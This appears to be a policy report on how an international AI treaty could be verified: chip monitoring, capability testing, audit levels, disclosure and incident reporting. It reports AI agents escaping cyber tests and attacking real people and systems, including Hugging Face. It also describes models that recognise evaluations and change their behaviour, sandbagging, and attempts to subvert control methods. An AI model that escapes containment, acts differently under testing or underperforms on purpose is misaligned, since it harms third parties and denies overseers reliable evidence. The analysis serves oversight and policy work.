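Training a large model on many chips usually requires very fast links between them. A treaty could allow fast links within a small approved group of chips and limit the speed of connections to chips outside it. One proposal would set the limit at 1 gigabyte per second, compared with the 600 gigabytes per second at which US export controls originally applied. Such a limit would reveal almost nothing about the operator's work. But newer training methods need far less communication between chips, and Ansari found no analysis showing which limit would stop frontier training without blocking legitimate scientific computing.

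Chips could also monitor themselves. The H100 already has counters that count its operations, but they were designed for finding faults, and the operator may be able to interfere with them. More secure designs put a separate monitoring processor inside a protected casing. Chips could also require a regularly renewed digital licence and slow to 1% of normal speed if the licence expires.

Baker and colleagues expect that built-in features could eventually give the most precise evidence, because they can record exactly what a chip ran. Their main concern is security. In 2024 Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's protected-computing features, and manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after selling a chip. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

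Licences also raise a political problem, since whoever issues them can switch off another country's chips. Ansari expects many states to reject licences if one government holds that power. The treaty could require several governments to agree before a licence lapses, but nobody has worked out such a system in detail. Monitoring without a remote switch would be easier for states to accept and would still give inspectors the evidence they need.

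### How ready each check is

| Check | What it can show | What it exposes | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Who should have each chip | Owners, suppliers and locations | Near-term for new chips; incomplete for old ones |
| Satellites and electricity records | Likely large sites | Customers' electricity use | Usable now above about 10 MW |
| Inspection | Whether declared chips are present and working | Building layout and equipment | Usable now, but needs many staff |
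| Power patterns | Whether chips are probably training a model | Timing and scale of work | Tested on single chips and in simulations |
| Traffic hashes | Whether recorded traffic matches the declaration | Only hashes to the authority; full data to a secure facility | Simulated; no hardware demonstration |
| Re-running samples | Whether declared training took place | Weights, code and data to a secure facility | Needs research |
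| Limits on links | That chips cannot easily work as one large cluster | Network layout | Near-term for external limits; speculative inside chips |
| Built-in features | What each chip ran, and how much | Potentially all of its work, unless encrypted | Needs research |

The surveys disagree most about how soon a treaty could be verified. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computing, but could after five years of serious effort. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) agree that many of the best technical methods are not ready, but argue that physical access can often replace them. MIRI adds that inspections could begin almost immediately.

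These positions are closer than they look. Harack and colleagues want methods that would protect secrets even if intelligence agencies used the data centre, while Scher and Thiergart assume that governments might let inspectors see more. A treaty could therefore start early with intrusive inspections and replace some of them as better instruments become available. If governments refuse them, they will have to wait for those instruments.

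The surveys also differ on which technology to develop first. Ansari gives priority to counting operations on the chip, but cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years before enough chips have the feature. By then, more countries may be able to make advanced chips, which would make it harder to require the feature everywhere. Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, instead proposes adding network recorders to existing data centres and re-running samples of their work. External devices like these are the better first investment for a treaty that has to cover chips already in use.

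Ansari considers the classification of computing work already usable where operators cooperate. In April 2026 he noted that no published study had measured how often power monitoring misidentifies other work as training. Kimpson's two papers have since provided the first figures, but only for one chip and a simulated building.

### What a state may refuse to show

A state can fairly refuse to let foreign inspectors read model weights, source code, training data, customers' files or users' conversations, because inspectors can count chips and measure electricity without them. The state should not be able to withhold the number and location of its chips, the site's total power use, or access to randomly chosen cabinets, since inspectors need these to check its declaration.

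Some checks, such as re-running a training sample, need secret material. As with managed access in chemical inspections, the host should have to answer the inspectors' question in a way that protects the secret. Baker and colleagues suggest a secure computing facility that both sides control. The inspectors provide and operate the computers, so they can trust the result. The host guards the building and checks everything that leaves it. The weights and data go in, but only a short answer, such as "pass" or "fail", comes out.

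Military and intelligence work is the hardest to verify. Harack and colleagues advise states to keep AI data centres away from other sensitive sites where possible, so that inspectors have no reason to go near those sites. If a state will not reveal anything about what a cluster does, the draft treaty lets it switch the cluster off and have inspectors confirm that it stays off. If the state refuses that too, the authority should report that it could not verify the site, and the members can decide how to respond.

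### Instruments that both sides can trust

The host will worry that a foreign instrument contains a hidden transmitter, and the inspectors will worry that the host has tampered with the instrument. Baker and colleagues recommend using simple instruments with published designs and having both sides examine the instruments before use. The host can take some of them apart, and inspectors can put the rest in cases that show whether anyone has opened them.

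**Example: choosing power meters**

The authority brings 20 identical meters to a data centre. The host picks ten at random, takes them apart and keeps them. The inspectors install the other ten.

If the authority had hidden transmitters in four of the meters, the host would have about a 4% chance of picking none of those four. If the authority had altered only one, the host would have a 50% chance of missing it. The host should therefore also limit what an installed meter can send.

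A power meter that sends two 16-bit readings a second transmits only 32 bits per second. At that rate, stealing a one-terabyte model would take almost 8,000 years, even if someone misused the whole connection. A network recorder is much riskier because it handles the secret data directly.

Cankaya and colleagues designed their recorder so that neither the host nor the inspectors have to trust the other side's processor. Glass splitters in the optical cable give each side its own copy of the signal, so the host can confirm that only hashes go to the authority, and the inspectors can confirm that the host has not changed them. When the device needs random numbers, each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two. As long as one side chooses honestly, the other cannot control the result.

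It is much harder to prove that a complex computer chip has no hidden functions. Cankaya would avoid this problem by having each side re-run the same work on computers it trusts, then comparing the results under controlled conditions. If the results differ, the comparison alone will not show which side is at fault. The treaty should therefore specify in advance how the two sides will repeat the test, and on whose machines.

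## Testing models for dangerous capabilities across borders

Even if two governments agree on exactly how a developer trained a model, they may not know what it can do. To find out, someone has to run a capability evaluation, a structured attempt to measure whether a model can carry out a specified harmful task or help a person do so. Companies, a few governments and a handful of private groups now run these evaluations, mostly under voluntary agreements.

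### How a capability evaluation works

Testers first describe who might want to cause harm, which steps they would have to complete, and where a model could help. They turn the hardest of those steps into tasks they can score. They then try to draw out everything the model can do, a process called elicitation. They may switch off its safeguards, give it software tools, rewrite their instructions or train it further on similar tasks. Finally, they compare the score with a baseline, such as the performance of people working without the model, and someone decides whether the difference is large enough to matter.

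Anthropic ran a biological trial of this kind before releasing its model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The threat was a person with basic technical training who wanted to obtain a biological weapon. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring one. A control group could use only the internet, while another group also had the model with its safeguards removed. Graders marked the plans against a detailed rubric. The control group averaged 25% and the group with the model 63%, each give or take 13 points:

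63 ÷ 25 ≈ 2.5 times the control group's score

The groups were small, so this ratio is imprecise. Comparing opposite ends of the two ranges gives a ratio as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3. Writing a good plan also doesn't prove that a person could do the laboratory work. Anthropic decided it could not rule out a serious danger and released the model with stricter safeguards. Another company or government could have interpreted the same results differently.

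Written tests cost less to repeat than trials with human participants. The Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025, has 322 questions about practical problems in virus laboratories. Expert virologists averaged about 22% on questions matched to their specialities, and OpenAI's o3 scored about 44%. Any institute with the questions can run such a test on any model, but it measures the real threat less directly than a human trial does.

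Results also depend on how hard the testers try. Suppose a model succeeds in 5% of its attempts to break into a test network. A tester who lets it try once will probably see a failure. Over 50 attempts, the chance of at least one success is:

1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 92%

A real attacker can keep trying. Even ten failed attempts in a row are weak evidence of safety, because a model that succeeds a quarter of the time would fail all ten about 6% of the time.

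### Who tests now

Developers do most of the testing themselves. They know their models best, but they also want to release them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes internal pressure on safety teams to narrow their work or approve a model early to meet a deadline.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the British government's science and technology department, tests models before release with the developers' agreement. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute. CAISI signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, covering access to major new models before and after release. According to Brundage and colleagues, the two institutes have found safety problems that developers fixed before release.

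Institutes do not need an agreement to test a model with downloadable weights. AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two recent open models, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. A country without access to American companies' unreleased models can therefore still learn a good deal about what will soon be widely available.

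Testing can itself cause harm. During a cyber evaluation, AISI gave AI agents internet access to match the tools an attacker would have. In a small number of runs, the agents used it to act against real people. AISI reported the incident in August 2026 and paused its riskiest cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes tighter controls on internet access, live monitoring and a review of how staff design the tests. AISI resumed most testing around the start of October. An agent that escapes from a test in one country could attack computers in another, so other governments have a direct interest in how securely each institute runs its tests.

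Private evaluators have recently begun working inside AI companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a non-profit, and named SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as other evaluators. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as evaluators. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to subvert the methods used to control them, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

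OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR reports in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Transluce also says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Its staff get six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the models' raw reasoning. They can also review selected tests and records of earlier runs. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

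### The international network's joint exercises

Governments set up the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China was not among them. The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

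Its first joint exercise was a pilot in which the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, answering from a supplied text without inventing facts, and using several languages. These abilities are ordinary, so they were safe to test first.

In the second exercise, led by Singapore, institutes tested two open models in ten languages, including Telugu, Farsi and Kiswahili. They translated more than 6,000 prompts on subjects such as privacy and violent crime. The strength of the models' safeguards and the reliability of the grading both varied with the language and the type of harm. Human reviewers and another AI model graded the answers, and they did not always agree. An institute that relied on automatic grading could therefore report a different result from one that used human reviewers for the same answers.

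A third exercise, in 2025, tested AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the United Kingdom led the work on cyberattacks. Testing an agent involves more choices than marking an answer. The testers must decide which tools it gets, how long it can work and how many times it may try, and each decision can change the score. The participants focused more on these problems of method than on the scores.

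The exercises have helped institutes find reasons their results might differ. They are weak evidence that two institutes would reach the same conclusion about a dangerous, unreleased model, because they were not designed to test this. A better trial would give several institutes the same model and threat description, let each choose its own methods, and compare the conclusions they reached without seeing each other's work.

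### Four levels of assurance

A reader of a test report also needs to know how much the testers had to accept without checking. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of frontier developers. These audits would cover a company's security, computing hardware and decision-making as well as its models.

| Level | Typical length | What auditors can examine | What they could still miss | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
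|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents | Abilities that take great effort to draw out; any deliberate concealment | Achievable |
| 2. Moderate | Months | Some model internals, training logs and compute records; staff in several departments | Hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
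| 3. High | Several years | All models, and any system or decision | Deception that compromises the monitoring equipment or involves several parties | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records of all computing; buildings, at short notice | Entirely new ways of cheating | Possibly late 2027 |

At level 1, auditors might report that they found no evidence in three weeks that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At level 2, they would repeat some of the company's tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They estimate, with great uncertainty, that level 1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000, level 2 $1 million or more, and higher levels several million dollars a year.

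Level 4 is meant to be "treaty-grade", meaning that its auditors would have to detect cheating even by a rich and determined company, as they might need to under an agreement between the United States and China. This requires chips that can prove what they ran, records that nobody can alter unnoticed, and several audit teams that do not depend on one another. Auditors would also take apart sample chips to look for tampering.

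The dates for levels 3 and 4 assume that large investments begin soon. Late 2027 looks optimistic for level 4 because, according to the estimate Ansari cites, chips that count their own operations are years away from wide use.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that talk of auditing is premature because companies do not yet make standard claims about loss of control that an auditor could confirm or refute. There is also no settled method for measuring whether a model would try to undermine its operators. Brundage and colleagues also acknowledge that no detailed, generally accepted criteria exist.

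Her objection is strongest for loss of control. Auditors can already check whether a model completes a defined cyber task, or whether a company followed its own release procedure. For less settled risks such as loss of control, an international standard should require testers to report their evidence and uncertainty, but should not yet certify models as safe.

### Models that recognise a test

AISI tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 and found that in 96% of cases it considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developer intends (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). OpenAI also says that its newer models can often detect when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

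Considering the possibility is not the same as acting on it. But Apollo Research says its earlier work with OpenAI demonstrated that awareness of testing affects how models behave. Consider a worst case, in which a model misbehaves in 1% of ordinary tasks but never when it suspects a test. If it suspected nothing, 500 test tasks would reveal the problem with a probability of:

1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 99%

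If it suspected a test in 96% of those tasks, only 20 would be informative, and the probability would fall to:

1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 18%

Models can also sandbag capability tests, which means deliberately performing below their ability. Testers can check for this by training the model further on the task to see whether its score jumps, or by examining its internal calculations. Both methods require deeper access to the model than sending it questions. More realistic test environments also help, because inconsistent data or tool responses can reveal to the model that it is being tested.

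Testers can also study how a model behaves outside tests. OpenAI, for example, monitors its models during training and internal use. An outside evaluator would need access to those records. Because models can recognize when they are being tested, an external evaluation without that access becomes less valuable every year.

### When the company controls the evidence

METR's 2026 work at Anthropic is a good example of what deep access can achieve. METR examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which matters because faster progress leaves less time to notice and correct dangerous behaviour. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal performance data, training compute, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewing about 15 employees. The team did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased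 models.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on the method of analysing the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when it includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

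Outsiders cannot fully check this conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it aimed to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. This concern is legitimate, and publishing the details could have worsened the risk METR was investigating. But readers must rely on METR's judgement of the redacted evidence.

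METR had negotiated the right to reveal that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them. It could also publicly disagree with its host. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

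Redaction on this scale can be avoided. Earlier in 2026, METR assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where it notes otherwise, none of the companies withheld anything important to its conclusions. The November assessment covered how Anthropic develops its models, a subject on which companies have more commercial secrets.

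An international regime could usefully distinguish between withholding evidence from the public and withholding it from every other expert. A second accredited team could read the full evaluation report at the company's offices and say whether it supports the conclusion. In the pilot at OpenAI, Transluce's complete findings will go only to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and that committee is independent of management but not of OpenAI.

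### Accrediting and paying the testers

Brundage and colleagues want a non-profit "auditor of auditors". Governments would approve its standards, and it could withdraw a tester's accreditation. Their main model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the United States created after the Enron accounting scandal. They suggest letting several governments appoint and remove the AI body's board members, so that no single country controls it. Many of the paper's authors work for organisations that do this kind of testing, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so governments should also seek advice from people with no stake in the market.

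Inspections are hard to carry out across borders. For more than a decade, China did not let the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, fully inspect accounting firms in mainland China and Hong Kong that audited companies listed in New York. China agreed to inspections in 2022, after a 2020 US law threatened to end trading in those companies' shares. It accepted foreign oversight of its auditors to keep access to a valuable market. An AI authority could use access to chips or customers in the same way.

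Accreditation should cover security as well as skill. AISI's incident is a reason to require live monitoring and tight limits on internet access before any institute, public or private, tests an agent for cyber abilities.

Payment is harder to settle because there are so few frontier developers. Financial regulators often see a threat to independence when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. A tester that served only five developers, each paying the same, would get 20% of its fees from each. Transluce, a charity, takes no fee from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace. This protects Transluce's independence, but donors may not fund every audit a treaty requires.

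Developers could instead pay a levy to the authority, which would choose the tester. The cost should not be an obstacle. At $30,000 each, the chips alone for a site with 100,000 H100s cost $3 billion, about 3,000 times the price of a level 2 audit.

### Accepting another state's results

Most countries lack the staff to test even one AI model for dangerous capabilities. If every country did test every model itself, developers would face dozens of similar examinations. States could share the work, as they already do for chemicals and computer security. Under an OECD system that dates from 1981, governments accept chemical safety data from one another's laboratories if the laboratories follow agreed test methods and pass inspections. Each government still decides for itself whether to allow the chemical. About 30 countries also recognise one another's security certificates for computer products,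 but generally only at the lower levels of assurance.

An AI agreement could combine these rules. States would accept the measurements from an accredited test at level 1 or 2, but keep the right to draw their own conclusions and ask for a retest. For the most dangerous capabilities, they could require testing by a joint team from at least two countries.

Joint testing teams matter most when the countries involved are rivals. In September 2025 CAISI reported that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking method, compared with 8% for American models. The measurement may well be right, but CAISI belongs to the US Commerce Department, whose secretary used the report to warn against relying on foreign AI. China would have little reason to accept the result, and the United States would be as wary of a Chinese test of an American model.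 If both had helped to choose the tasks and watched the scoring, each would find it harder to dismiss the result.

### Sharing dangerous tests

Some test material is dangerous in itself. An answer key for a biological test may contain the knowledge testers hope the model lacks, and a successful cyber test may produce a working attack on real software. Institutes can safely share threat descriptions, scoring methods and overall results with every member state, but they should keep biological answer keys, working attacks and models without safeguards in secure facilities, where accredited visitors can examine them.

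Developers and testers may eventually be able to run a test without revealing their secrets to each other. OpenMined, a non-profit, has tried software for this with Anthropic and AISI. The developer's model runs on the tester's questions inside a protected area of a chip, designed so that neither side can see the other's material. So far they have used it only on small systems that no customer relies on. But if a test finds a flaw in software that hospitals or power companies use, the affected countries need a warning and a repair, even if they never see the attack.

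### Disputing a finding

At OpenAI, a disagreement over Transluce's access or redactions goes first to a company contact, then to executives and the board's safety committee, all of whom are part of the organisation being assessed. Brundage and colleagues propose outside arbitration when the parties cannot agree. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditors should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do.

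A developer should see a draft of the findings and have a short, fixed period to correct factual errors, such as testers using an outdated version of the model or marking a harmless answer as dangerous. The record should include the developer's objections and the testers' reply. If the developer disputes the score itself, a second accredited institute can repeat the test with new tasks, while any safeguards triggered by the first result stay in place.

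The rules must also stop a developer from asking for retests until one goes its way. If a test wrongly clears a dangerous model 10% of the time, the chance that at least one of three independent retests clears it is:

1 − 0.9^3 ≈ 27%

The authority should therefore set the number of retests beforehand and judge all the results together. Other states should be able to request a retest on the same terms, because a developer has no reason to dispute a finding that wrongly clears its model.

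## Deciding what is disclosed, to whom and how fast

Chip registers, inspections and capability tests produce information that some people need and others could misuse. A data centre's floor plan, for example, could help both an inspector and a saboteur. Timing also matters, because a hospital can't repair a software flaw until it knows about it.

### Six kinds of information and five recipients

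The authority has to check declarations and pass on warnings. Other states have to protect their own people and judge whether their rivals are keeping the rules. Accredited auditors need to repeat enough of a developer's work to confirm its conclusions. People whom a model has harmed, or may harm, need to protect themselves and find out who is responsible. The public, including journalists and legislators, has to judge both the companies and their regulators. The table proposes what each should receive and why.

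| | The authority | Other states | Accredited auditors | People affected | The public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Compute holdings** | Serial numbers and addresses, to choose chips to inspect | Totals by country and large owner, to notice a build-up | Records of the developer's clusters, to look for undeclared work | The operator of the chips involved, to direct a claim | National totals, to see how much compute the regime covers |
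| **Training runs** | Size, dates and site in advance, to compare with readings from the site | Number of large runs and any undeclared one, to decide whether to request an inspection | Logs and snapshots, to repeat samples | The developer of the model that harmed them, to know whom to claim against | Rough size of each released model, to see which duties apply |
| **Test results** | Scores, methods and uncertainty, to decide which duties apply | Conclusions and uncertainty, to prepare defences | Questions, transcripts and the model, to repeat tests | Findings about the harm they suffered, to support a claim | Types of ability tested and conclusions, to compare developers |
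| **Safeguards** | Design and known failures, to require repairs | Whether they meet the standard, to decide whether to admit the model | Working details, to try to defeat them | Whether they failed, to decide whether to keep using the product | General description and limits, to hold the developer to it |
| **Security** | Audit findings, to judge the risk of theft | Whether the developer meets the standard, and a warning if someone steals weights, to prepare defences | Network plans and access records, to test defences | Whether their own data leaked, to protect themselves | The standard met and who checked it, to judge the developer's promises |
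| **Incidents** | A short report at once and a full one later, to warn others | Immediate warning if their systems are involved, to repair them | Complete logs, to establish the cause | What happened and what to do, to limit the damage | A summary once it is safe, to see patterns and judge the response |

Other states would get totals instead of site addresses, because an attacker could use the addresses to choose targets. Iran raised the same danger about nuclear inspections. A state that suspected cheating could ask the authority, which has the addresses, to inspect. Withholding addresses offers limited protection, since satellites already show most of the largest sites.

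Auditors would see more information about tests, safeguards and security than the authority would, but only at the developer's offices, and they could not keep copies. If the authority collected every company's model weights and network plans, its computers would become a prime target for spies.

Existing disclosure laws do the least for the people affected by AI incidents. Under California's frontier AI law, SB 53, officials may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but the reports are exempt from public-records requests, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Someone injured in an incident therefore could not use such a request to obtain the report.

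### When secrecy is justified

A cheaper way to train models is a legitimate trade secret, but the advantage it gives usually fades as competitors catch up. A regime could let a company withhold a trade secret from the public for 12 months and require new reasons for any extension.

Details of a site's defences should stay secret while the defences are in use. A software flaw should stay secret until the software's owner has fixed it, and instructions for making a pathogen should stay secret permanently. None of this justifies hiding that an incident took place or which country's systems it affected. Embarrassment and the risk of a lawsuit are not sufficient reasons for secrecy.

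SB 53 allows companies to redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. The rule is sensible, but it has a large gap because no independent person has to read the full text. As with METR's redacted findings, the authority or a second auditor should see the complete version.

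### What four existing standards demand

**The EU Code of Practice** for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's first list, in August 2025, had 26 signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Before releasing a model that poses systemic risk, a signatory must send the Commission's AI Office a report on the model's risks, tests and safeguards. It must also use independent evaluators unless it cannot find qualified ones or the model is similar to one already shown to be safe.

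**California's SB 53** has applied since January 2026 and requires safety frameworks covering catastrophic risks, meaning those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, the bill sets no particular standard for these disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage the risks. Developers also send summaries of internal risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months or on another reasonable schedule, as *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* explains.

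**New York's RAISE Act** takes effect in January 2027. The legislature amended it to follow California's law closely, but the act sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Illinois has enacted a third such law, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with the other two.

The Hiroshima Process framework is a questionnaire that the OECD, an organisation of mostly high-income countries, runs for the G7. Twenty organisations answered the first round in 2025, before its May 2026 update.

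| Standard | Binding? | What the public receives | What only officials receive | Outside check before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | No, but the AI Act behind it is | Summaries of frameworks and model reports, where needed | Full frameworks and model reports; serious incidents | Usually, with exceptions |
| SB 53 | Yes | Safety frameworks; a report on each new model | Summaries of internal risks; critical safety incidents | Not required, but large developers must disclose how far outsiders were involved |
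| RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Much the same as in California | Critical safety incidents | Not required |
| Hiroshima framework | No | Developers' answers | Nothing further | None |

The Hiroshima answers are the easiest to obtain, but they are the weakest evidence because nobody audits them. The EU model report is much stronger evidence, but outsiders may see only a summary.

### Whether developers comply

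None of the four appears to have a published compliance rate. The closest measure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which university researchers score companies on how much they disclose about their models. In 2025 the average for 13 companies was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The researchers had made the criteria more demanding, so the fall does not prove that companies became more secretive. The index also does not measure whether the disclosures are true.

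California's approach is known as "trust but verify", a phrase from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Companies design and disclose their own safety practices, and the government checks their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) defends this as a way to gather evidence before legislators commit to detailed rules that may soon be out of date. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) objects that the law provides "disclosure of intentions" where verified compliance is needed.

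A dispute in September supports both views. OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had released new models without publishing these assessments and may have broken California's AI safety law, SB 53, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. Outsiders could raise the complaint only because OpenAI's commitment was public, but they could not tell whether the company had skipped the assessments or simply not published them. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation (Future of Privacy Forum, *California’s SB 53*), which is about the price of 33 H100 chips.

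The EU has stronger powers to obtain information. Its AI Office can demand documents, gain access to models and require corrective measures, although it prefers to begin with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that in July the office was adding 38 staff and had launched a confidential whistleblower tool.

The EU AI Office sent formal information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic in the autumn, after AI agents from both companies had broken into other organisations' systems. The office had judged the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews reporting. A regulator that could only receive reports, without asking follow-up questions, would have had to accept those disclosures.

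### The duty to warn after Chernobyl

Most disclosures can wait for a quarterly report, but some incidents require a warning within hours. A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded early on 26 April 1986. On the morning of 28 April, fallout on workers' shoes set off radiation alarms at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden. The Soviet Union first acknowledged the accident publicly that evening, almost 68 hours after the explosion. Until then, neighbouring governments had no reason to warn people not to give children contaminated milk.

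Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident five months later, and more than 130 states have since joined. When an accident may spread significant radiation across a border, the state responsible must:

- notify the states that are or may be affected "forthwith", directly or through the IAEA, with the time, place and nature of the accident;
- promptly supply information that would help them limit the harm, such as the likely cause, the weather, radiation measurements and the protective steps it has taken;
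- respond promptly when an affected state asks for more.

Each member also names a contact point, and the IAEA keeps its own open day and night. These arrangements cost little and let governments know in advance whom to call in an emergency.

The convention has important gaps. It does not define "forthwith" in hours. The state where the accident happens decides whether the release could be significant for its neighbours, and it faces no penalty for deciding wrongly. States may choose whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large reprocessing plant, but Russia denied responsibility and no state reported an accident.

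Nuclear fallout sets off radiation alarms in other countries, but when an AI agent copies files from a foreign server, the victim may not notice. An AI treaty would therefore depend even more than a nuclear one on the developer's honesty and on the authority's right to inspect the developer's logs.

### A public scale of severity

In 1990 the IAEA and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency introduced the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES). Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and levels 4 to 7 are accidents. Each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below. Chernobyl and the 2011 Fukushima accident are the only events at level 7.

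Officials rate an event by harm to people and the environment, by damage to the barriers inside the plant, and by the failure of safety systems even if nothing escaped. An AI scale should copy the third test. An agent that broke out of its test environment but did no damage would still receive a rating because the containment had failed.

The scale is poorly suited to triggering a warning, however, because an accurate rating takes time. Japan first rated Fukushima at level 4, then raised it to 5 after a week and to 7 after a month. Participating countries are asked to tell the IAEA within 24 hours about events at level 2 or above, but a government that underestimates the severity may not think it has to. An AI treaty should base the duty to warn on simple facts, such as unauthorised access to a foreign system, and leave the rating for later.

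Governments use no equivalent scale for AI. The OECD runs a monitor that collects news reports and sorts them into incidents, which caused harm, and hazards, which could have. Its entry *US Government Restricts Release of Advanced AI Models Over Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026) has the severity label "AI hazard", but the explanation attached to one of the articles classifies it as background information that reports no new hazard. Press monitoring can reveal trends but is too unreliable a basis for deciding who should receive an urgent warning.

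### Deadlines in AI laws

By July 2025 only China and the EU had made incident reporting mandatory for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). American state laws requiring such reporting came later.

| Rule | Deadline after the developer learns of the incident | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for models with systemic risk | "Without undue delay" | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
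| EU Code of Practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | The same |
| SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | California's Office of Emergency Services; an appropriate authority in urgent cases |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | 72 hours | New York's Department of Financial Services |

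A separate EU rule covers high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists early warning and accountability as the two main purposes of incident reporting. A warning must be fast, even if it is incomplete, but establishing who was responsible requires accuracy. The EU code addresses both needs by asking for a short first report, updates every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

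The definition of an incident matters more than the reporting deadline. Under SB 53, a developer must report losing control of a model only if this causes death or injury. It must also report a model that deceives it to get around its monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. In July, OpenAI models escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California said the break-in did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI then asked the state to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

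OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in to the EU's AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act required this disclosure but may not require disclosure of similar incidents in future. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental-rights law. A break-in that leads to none of these is hard to classify.

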